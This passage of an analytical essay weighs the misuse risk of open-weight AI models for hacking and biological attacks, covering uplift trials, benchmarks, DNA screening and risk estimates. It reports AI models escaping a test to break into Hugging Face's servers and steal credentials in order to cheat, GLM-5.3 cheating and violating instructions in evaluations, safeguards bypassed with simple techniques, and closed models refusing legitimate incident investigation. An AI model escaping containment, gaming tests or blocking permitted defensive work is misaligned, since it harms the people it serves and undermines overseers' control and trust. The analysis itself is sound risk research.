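Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. The planners had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's has a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, or with AI lowering it considerably. They make a tenfold increase very unlikely for those participants using those models.

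Most of the models in the trial were from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year, people can now download better models than those. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the trial on novices' laboratory work, along with newer findings that frontier models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA. The two results are compatible, because a beginner can receive accurate guidance and still fail to carry it out.

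The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. The organisers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and never asking anyone to join the steps into one project. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could spend years.

Later results from more experienced people might look quite different. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, which would explain why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped these novices. If that is right, the uplift in biology now goes mainly to the few people who need it least. More reliable models would change this, because users would no longer have to catch the models' mistakes.

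### Hacking

Hacking tests can be more realistic because hacking itself takes place on computers. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from the runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The simulation also starts each attack inside the network and has no active defenders.

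An attack that stops at step 11 of 32 would usually count as a failure when estimating s, but a real attacker can take over when the model gets stuck, roughly as the human operator did in the Vapor Panda campaign. Attackers can also try again cheaply. If a single run had a 2 per cent chance of success, 100 independent runs would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success and would cost $4,600 at AISI's estimate of $46 per run. Against an alert defender the runs would not be independent, since an early failure might give the attacker away. Still, a hacker gets many more tries than someone who has to grow cells for weeks.

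Testers also look at whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this with 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage reached. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21 per cent for GLM-5.2, 38 for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent when CAISI tested it. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was strongest on short, bounded tasks. It also solved three tasks that required several steps and a change of approach after a first failure.

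SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like the second kind, which could explain the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. When the weights are public, refusing openly malicious requests hardly matters, because an attacker can rephrase the request or use an altered copy of the model.

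Z.AI released its successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, and it closed much of the gap. Anthropic, a competitor, tested it on ExploitBench and counted only complete attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On this one test, open-weight models took about four months to match a closed model from April.

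Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, but they note that CAISI's assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

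Kumari describes one experiment in which a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined known flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. It needed 20 minutes of human attention. That is a large saving for a professional, but the person paying attention was presumably skilled, so the experiment is weak evidence about beginners. (The FBI's warning that unskilled people were running complicated attacks with ARTEX is better evidence on that.)

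High scores can also mislead. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but violate its instructions in separate evaluations. A real target has no answer key to find, so testers have to discount correct answers that a model got by cheating. But a model that ignores rules to reach its goal may be quite useful to a criminal.

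### What developers concluded

Developers make their own judgments before a release. OpenAI's worst-case study of its gpt-oss models, from August 2025, found that gpt-oss-120b performed worse than the closed model o3, even after the company had trained gpt-oss-120b for misuse. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" in both biology and hacking, and its rules require stronger protections only at that level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI published the weights because of these findings. The study was unusually careful for a company judging its own product, but its conclusion does not apply to models released a year later.

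By June 2026 the judgments were less reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Mythos 5 is closed, but if the usual lag between closed and open-weight models holds for this ability, a model with public weights could offer similar help within a year.

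Few attackers are well resourced, but the help a model gives them could still account for much of the risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group as well equipped as Aum Shinrikyo makes an attempt once every fifty years, and a model raises its chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent. That adds 0.2 / 50 = 0.004 successful attacks a year. If lone individuals also made three attempts a year, the model would have to raise each attempt's chance of success by about 0.13 percentage points to add as much. Whether it could do that for a novice depends on which obstacles remain once the novice has a good plan.

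Neither company's assessment gives a value for s, and official bodies have not published one. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) says that developers, in their reports, and the risk teams at AISI and CAISI now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. "Credible" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.

### What stands in the way after good advice

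A person with a perfect plan for a biological attack would still need hands-on skill, materials, money, time and secrecy. The table gives invented chances that a lone novice gets past each of these barriers, assuming they have passed the ones above it. The middle column is for a model that supplies a perfect plan but teaches no better than the models in the laboratory trial, so the chance of acquiring the skill is multiplied by 1.4. The last column is for a superhuman system that can also teach, hire and act.

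| Barrier | No AI | Perfect plan | System that teaches, hires and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Hands-on skill | 5% | 7% | 50% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Money | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Time and patience | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Secrecy | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| All of them | 0.0025% | 0.07% | 5.4% |

The perfect plan makes success 28 times as likely, but the chance is still only about one in 1,400. The system that acts raises it to about one in 19, a further 77-fold increase. Most tests of biological ability measure progress towards the perfect plan, but the largest part of the danger from a superhuman AI would come from its ability to act.

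The system would lower some barriers more than others. It could watch a novice through a camera and correct their technique, or it could hire trained people and divide the work so that none of them understood its purpose. The Soviet Biopreparat programme shows that dividing work this way can succeed on a large scale, though it had a state behind it. Money is probably the easiest barrier to remove, if the system can earn or steal it online. The person would also need much less patience, because they would only have to give the order.

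Materials are harder for the system to provide, because somebody else owns them. It could write a convincing order, but the seller would still decide whether to fill it, and some sellers of synthetic DNA check what customers order. Secrecy might even become more difficult. A loner with a superhuman assistant needs fewer accomplices than Aum did, so fewer people could talk, but each purchase, payment and hired worker leaves a trace that reading at home would not.

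Most of this list does not apply to hacking. The attacker needs no laboratory or controlled materials, and the model can do the work itself, so s has probably risen faster for hacking than for biology. But an attacker who broke into a hospital system or a power grid to kill thousands would still depend on how the equipment behaved and how quickly its operators restored it.

### Whether physical barriers would last

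Some people expect physical barriers to persist however good the advice becomes. The laboratory trial supports this view, at least for novices and mid-2025 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the trials and similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Aum's failure with biological weapons, despite its resources, is also evidence for this view.

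Current models are also weak at the judgment that laboratory work demands. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), AI systems design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best system averages less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. A person who trusted such a system could waste months on a false lead. This weakness matters more for inventing a new method than for repeating one that others have already made work.

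The opposing view is that each physical barrier is just another task, and a system superhuman in nearly all fields would be good at those too. The laboratory trial also partly supports this view. Specialists had thought growing cells was hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it, and five of them completed the entire core sequence. So a patient beginner can already learn from videos at least some of the skill that supposedly passes only from person to person.

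*ABC-Bench* reports a more direct demonstration, in which OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote and ran a procedure on a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. Novices in the trial received many wrong answers on this type of work. Here the robot carried out the model's instructions, so a beginner didn't have to. But someone still has to own the robot and keep it supplied, and a whole project requires much more than one successful procedure.

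The two sides are partly talking about different systems. The trial and *TwinLab-Bench* are evidence about models that make mistakes a good scientist would avoid, and by definition a superhuman system would make fewer. They help estimate when the problem would arise, but they can't show that the barriers would hold against a much better model. The other side's demonstrations took place in equipped laboratories or on undefended networks, where somebody had already removed many of the barriers.

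Some physical limits don't depend on intelligence. Cells take time to grow, and a three-week experiment takes three weeks no matter who runs it. A better planner needs fewer experiments but probably still needs some, because nobody can work out everything about a living organism in advance. Waiting for those experiments would slow an attack and give others more time to notice it.

However, the table applies only if the system follows a route somebody has already thought of. A superhuman system might find one that needs no scarce materials and little skill, as in Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Software seems to contain many such shortcuts. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in network equipment. We don't know whether biology contains them too, which depends on whether we live in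 what Nielsen calls a Friendly World.

The view that barriers are only further tasks seems right about skill, money and patience, which are the attacker's own problems. Materials and secrecy are more likely to remain barriers, because they depend on what sellers, neighbours, banks and police do, and they could have AI too.

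## Allowing for defenders who have AI too

An attacker with a perfect plan can still fail because a supplier refuses an order, a bank reports a payment or a hospital restores its computers from a backup. The success chance (s) depends on defenders as well as on the model. If defenders stop nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise work, the expected number of successful attacks falls as much as it would if only a tenth as many people had access. Better defence also works against people who use stolen weights, an older model or no AI at all.

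Defenders will have AI too, and they far outnumber attackers. Whether millions of well-meaning users would outmatch a few murderers, as supporters of open weights often conclude, depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several things, including the damage attacks do and the effort they take. This estimate depends on how s changes once both sides have the new model.

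### The case for giving everyone the same tools

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by 25 companies and other organisations on 24 July, opposes restrictions on open weights. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others soon added their names, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They also expect many independent teams to find and fix more flaws than a few companies would.

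Their precedent is open-source software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Swire's explanation of why openness works there. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and publishing them prompts programmers to fix them. But an army that publishes a map of its land mines learns little from outsiders and mainly helps the enemy.

Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had published an example eight days before the letter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that broke into some of the company's servers, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. AI helped the company notice the intrusion by picking out suspicious signals from its security logs. The security team then submitted its records to leading closed models to work out what the attacker had done. The models'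 safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. With the model's help, it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were looking for a way to cheat on it. A public model was therefore useful for investigating an attack by some of the most advanced closed models. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can get in defenders' way. The Indian Express reports that security researchers had already complained about this with Anthropic's models.

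The episode is weaker evidence that public weights help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 helped only after the break-in. A closed developer could have approved the security team in advance for a version with fewer refusals, although the team would have had to send its credentials to another company. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The letter's security argument is also only about hacking, where defenders have the best chance of keeping up with attackers.

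### Finding flaws and fixing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of hacking, a program has N undiscovered flaws. Suppose that the attacker and the defender each find x of them at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use

x × (1 − x/N)

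flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defender will have fixed about one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 left. But if each finds 90, only nine remain, and if each finds all 100, none do.

Better tools help attackers at first, while each side is finding flaws that the other has missed, and help defenders later, once they have found nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough army can hold the whole border. Nobody knows how many flaws are left in today's important software, so it is hard to say whether better tools would now help attackers or defenders.

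Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also supports a better argument for open weights than the letter's. They show that defenders do better when the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Two people who run the same public AI on the same program probably will. A software company that ran GLM-5.3 on its own code before attackers did could fix many of the flaws they would have found.

However, the model assumes that a fix protects everyone immediately. If the defender finds all 100 flaws but a fifth of users never install the updates, the attacker can still use all 100 against that fifth. The updates may even help the attacker, because models like GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into working attacks. A hospital with an old scanner that can't be updated may be worse off after someone finds and announces a flaw in it.

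*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. A million helpful users can find flaws, but they can't make a water company install the fixes. If 99 per cent of 10,000 hospitals are up to date, an attacker still has 100 to choose from. Defenders of well-maintained software will probably have the advantage in the long run. The danger is greatest in the years before then, and for organisations that are slow to update.

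### Why disease is different

Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He agreed with much of it and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse. He worried, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

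Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those few days, because testing, manufacturing and distribution took up nearly all the time.

An outbreak grows while defenders work. If 10 people are infected at the start and cases double every week, there are about 10,000 cases after 10 weeks and 10 million after 20, ignoring immunity and the precautions people would take. Responding in 10 weeks instead of 20 would therefore cut the number of cases about a thousandfold, so defensive AI could be very valuable if it sped up the slow steps.

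Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their two conditions for defenders to eventually gain the advantage are useful here. Defenders must be able to cover every route of attack, and fully covering a route must reliably stop attacks along it. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, on average two of 10 missiles get through against 10 interceptors and 20 of 100 get through against 100, so the defender is worse off when both sides invest more.

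Vaccines have a similar weakness, because nobody can stockpile them against every possible virus, including viruses that don't exist yet. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of a model that is very good at predicting proteins but still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Masks and clean indoor air come closer to meeting the conditions because they work against almost any airborne disease, but people need to have them before the outbreak.

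Amodei's argument is persuasive about response times. His assumption that an attacker would find the materials "widely available" is less certain, because suppliers can refuse to sell them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours the attacker and that AI may increase the advantage. Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. Tests can show how much a model would help an attacker, but not how fast a country could vaccinate its people.

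Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, disputes the claim that "good AIs" would defeat "bad AIs" because there are more good people. His two main objections are that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well, and that even if most AIs did, the minority could choose the time and method that give the attacker the greatest advantage. Being outnumbered matters little to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. For example, the attacker could develop a disease in secret and release it all at once.

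Bengio adds that armies have mostly avoided biological weapons because a disease could spread back to their own side and kill them, and that an AI bent on eliminating humanity would not have this worry. Most human attackers would worry about being killed, though the few who are willing to die would not.

### Time to prepare

If defence against disease is slow, it has to start before attackers have the model. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see what the best models will soon let attackers do, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

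Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that a government can keep track of the few companies that train the best models, but that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap enough to spread beyond them. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors must watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks permanent restriction would be invasive and ineffective, so society should use the time before an ability spreads to become harder to attack.

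She thinks the buffer could be lengthened if developers delayed the public release of dangerous abilities or researchers forecast those abilities earlier. Forecasting could add more time, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only about half a year. If researchers could predict an ability two years before it appeared in a closed model, defenders would have two and a half years to prepare.

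Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more detailed account of what defenders could do with the time. They divide measures by the point at which each one interrupts an attack:

- **Avoidance** makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. International agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists are an example.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to do its initial harm, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in the software that runs a power grid.
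- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

Avoidance mostly lowers w, and defence lowers s. Remedy can also lower s, because if the power comes back within hours, an attack that would have killed thousands may kill only a few and no longer count as mass harm.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Carrying out the response is often the slowest step. They note that measures against smoking took decades to put into practice after the harm was widely understood.

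A buffer is therefore useful only if somebody acts during it. Toner thought a buffer had already begun for novices making known pathogens, because OpenAI had said in early 2025 that its models were on the cusp of giving them meaningful help. The laboratory trial that summer suggests this was premature for hands-on work. The United States did not announce a new policy on checking orders for synthetic DNA, one of the first measures on Toner's list, until November 2026.

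### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for the United States to make screening compulsory. They may agree on this because it costs AI developers almost nothing.

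Under the policy of 5 November, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, which must screen orders and customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reporting from *Science* that the government will phase in the policy over 340 days, until October 2027. Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that it leaves out everyone without federal funding, which would include most lone attackers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it does not apply abroad or to machines already in laboratories, and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. The agency that must enforce the policy did not receive enough money to do so.

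Congress could extend screening to all customers, and Senator Cotton's office lists two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among the supporters of a bill that would. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want their competitors held to the same rule, but that doesn't make the rule worse.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so the screening target cannot be met without some of them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American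 customers.

Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that nine in ten of those would catch a dangerous one. An attacker who picks one supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the order filled. If refused customers can try elsewhere, five attempts give an 81 per cent chance that at least one supplier fills it. If the police stop the attacker after the first refusal, the chance stays at 28 per cent. Reporting suspicious orders could therefore do more good than raising the share of suppliers that screen by a few percentage points.

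Screening also needs regular maintenance. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers showed in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests. The software's makers had released fixes before the study appeared. In that case, defenders had advance warning, few programs to repair and a reason to hurry, and the buffer worked as Toner hopes.

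### How long the defences take

Few defences are that quick. In the table, the times without a named source are rough guesses.

| Defence | Time to put it in place |
|---|---|
| Fixing a known fault in screening software | Months |
| DNA screening for federally funded American researchers | 340 days from the policy (王) |
| DNA screening by most suppliers worldwide | Until 2030, if the targets succeed (Monrad and colleagues) |
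| Installing urgent fixes on well-run computer systems | Days to weeks |
| Replacing equipment that nobody can update in hospitals and power plants | 5 to 20 years |
| Planning and practising recovery from an attack on the power grid | 1 to 2 years |
| Stockpiling good masks for essential workers | 1 to 2 years |
| Systems that detect new diseases early | 2 to 5 years |
| A vaccine against a new virus | About a year, plus distribution |
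| A vaccine against a whole family of viruses | 10 years or more |

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by half a year, only the fastest of these can be finished in time. The rest have to start on the basis of a forecast, and governments seldom spend much in response to forecasts. A small attack of the kind Alexander expects might persuade them to spend more, but it would not make factories any faster to build.

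Toner admits her strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive at once, or somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer. She still thinks using whatever time there is makes more sense than focusing on restricting access. That seems right for abilities that will spread regardless. But for a developer with a dangerous model and no imminent rival, waiting to publish the weights is itself one of the easiest ways to give defenders time.

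### Whether a stronger closed AI would be enough

If closed models stay ahead, defenders could always use a better model than attackers have. In a footnote, Toner considers using next year's model to defend against hackers who use this year's, and she expects this to work to some extent in some cases. Bernardi and colleagues similarly suggest that defenders could use the best systems to find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them with widely available ones.

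Defenders would also have far more computing power than a lone attacker, which would be a large advantage. A government could run a million copies of a superhuman AI to look for flaws in its power grid.

A lead in intelligence matters less when the attacker's model is already good enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that as a field approaches the limit of what is possible, there may be little or no lead left. Suppose the open model can help someone make a virus about as deadly as biology permits. The closed model's extra ability then helps defenders only if a good defence exists and people can put it in place quickly enough.

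A superhuman AI might also speed up the defenders' physical work. It could design vaccines that existing factories can make, or plan a distribution campaign in detail, including refrigeration. But somebody would have to build the factories beforehand and let the AI direct them. Giving one system that much control requires great trust in it, yet the attack on Hugging Face came from a leading developer's closed models.

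A stronger closed AI could plausibly be enough to defend against hackers if the owners of vulnerable systems cooperate. It probably would not be enough against a contagious disease unless it could also stop the attack before the disease was released, which would require monitoring what people were doing.

### What defenders would have to watch

Some monitoring is fairly unintrusive. DNA suppliers see only what customers order, and companies that rent out AI chips could check who wants several hundred of them. Neither would notice someone who runs an altered model on a home computer and asks it for advice. Catching that person before they bought anything would mean inspecting private computers or watching people directly.

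Bostrom describes the extreme version, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI sorts through the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks dangerous. A superhuman AI would make the sorting cheap. But even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose that 300 million people can run the model and 30 of them attempt mass killing each year. A system that caught all 30 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent people annually would raise about 300,000 false alarms a year, or 10,000 for every real attacker.

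It would also be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It adds that this was feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium. Weights need no such scarce material, so monitoring would have to cover every country where people own computers.

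Some people might accept all this if the alternative were losing a city every year, but the system would give whoever ran it great power to control everyone else. In his July post, Amodei ranks misuse by individuals second among his concerns, behind an authoritarian government using powerful AI to dominate other countries or repress its own people.

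## A worked estimate, and how such estimates go wrong

Better defences lower the success chance (s), but whether they lower it enough depends on how many people attempt an attack. Putting numbers on all three factors shows what a given set of guesses implies.

Every input in this first calculation is illustrative. Suppose that ten million people or groups can run a released model without effective safeguards, that one in a million of them tries to cause mass harm in a given year, and that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. That makes ten attempts a year, and

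10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 0.1

successful attacks a year. Over five years the expected number is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.

Ten million is far below the several hundred million people who could afford to rent a server for Kimi K3, because it is meant to be closer to the number who would go to the trouble of running such a model. An attempt rate of one in a million is at the top of the range that past violence suggests, but people who seek out an altered model are not a random sample of the public. Counting all 300 million who could pay would give the same ten attempts at a rate of one in 30 million. The 1 per cent chance is between two invented earlier, 0.07 per cent for a loner with a perfect plan and 5.4 per cent for a loner whose AI can also teach, hire and act.

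If the attempt rate is ten times lower, the five-year chance falls from 39 to about 5 per cent. If it is ten times higher, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. If only 10,000 actors have access, at the original attempt rate, the chance is about 0.05 per cent.

The marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Suppose that without the release, the same ten million people would still have search engines, textbooks and older models, and would make five attempts a year between them instead of ten, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. That gives an average of 0.005 successes a year, or a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one success over five years. The release then adds 0.095 successes a year and raises the five-year chance by about 37 percentage points.

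Now suppose that a nearly equal model is already public, and that people using it would make ten attempts a year, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of success. The new release then adds only 0.02 successes a year and raises the five-year chance of at least one success from 33 to 39 per cent.

### Which input matters most

Because the three factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them changes the expected number of attacks tenfold. The factor with the widest plausible range therefore affects the estimate most. The ranges in this table are guesses, and each row changes one factor while keeping the others at their original values.

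| Input | Range | Chance of at least one success in five years | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (A) | 1 million to 100 million | 5% to 99% | Fairly well: prices and hardware are public, but nobody counts the people who run altered models |
| Attempt rate (w) | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.05% to 99% | Very poorly: attempts are rare and many go unrecorded |
| Success chance (s) | 0.01% to 10% | 0.5% to 99% | Poorly: tests cover parts of an attack, and more of them in hacking than in biology |

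The three ranges span two, four and three orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined range spans √(2² + 4² + 3²), or about 5.4, orders of magnitude. A perfect count of everyone with access would narrow that only to 5.0. Knowing the attempt rate exactly would narrow it to 3.6, but the attempt rate is also the hardest input to learn about.

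In an example from GovAI, public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told GovAI they felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, about thirty times the public rate.

Experts on hacking have the same difficulty. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine of them estimated how AI would change one type of attack. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than about the chance of success, though a probability cannot exceed one, which limits how far apart such answers can be. Across the study's nine types of attack, more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage all contributed to the added risk, and no single factor accounted for most of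 it. Improving only the estimate of w would therefore not be enough.

### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

GovAI's model of bioterrorism, by Luca Righetti, is the closest published match to this calculation. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti divides the people who could afford the equipment into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many would succeed in the laboratory, how many of those would get past obstacles such as DNA screening and the police, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimates the chance that a released virus spreads widely.

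He puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without further help from AI, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory trial, and helps them draw up satisfactory plans for an attack. The yearly chance then rises to about 1 per cent (0.15 to 13), and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

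Righetti's central values, converted into the three factors used here, imply about 2.6 attempts a year without AI, each with a 0.06 per cent chance of causing an epidemic. With AI they imply about 5.2 attempts a year, each with a 0.2 per cent chance. The sevenfold increase in risk therefore comes from twice as many attempts, each about three and a half times as likely to succeed. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI but about a fifth with it.

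This result depends partly on an assumption that conflicts with Amodei's. Amodei thinks that people with dangerous skills are less inclined to mass murder than others. Righetti assumes in his baseline that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as science graduates because, he argues, they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. If Amodei is right, the baseline should be lower and AI would multiply it by more than seven. Neither has enough cases to settle the point.

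### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

A less detailed method is to ask many people for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3 per cent. The experts then considered thirteen capabilities AI might gain. Their median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

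The estimate fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4, removing almost nine tenths of the increase, assuming three measures were combined: a requirement that the most advanced models have closed weights, protections against tricking those models into helping, and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers. Because the lower figure assumes all three, it doesn't show how much closed weights alone would achieve.

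Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had risen fivefold by then. The laboratory trial of novices that summer, in which o3 was among the available models, suggests that it had not.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for similar forecasts before that trial's results came out, and 65 of them answered again afterwards. The median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The respondents' median was 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, so they expected a fivefold improvement in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. The increase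 in risk may be smaller partly because "human-caused" outbreaks in this survey include laboratory accidents, which better advice for novices would not make more common.

### Greenblatt's estimate and why he does not oppose release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher concerned mainly with the risk that AI systems will take over, estimated the harm from public weights in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, published soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year, in expectation, than keeping the models closed and well safeguarded.

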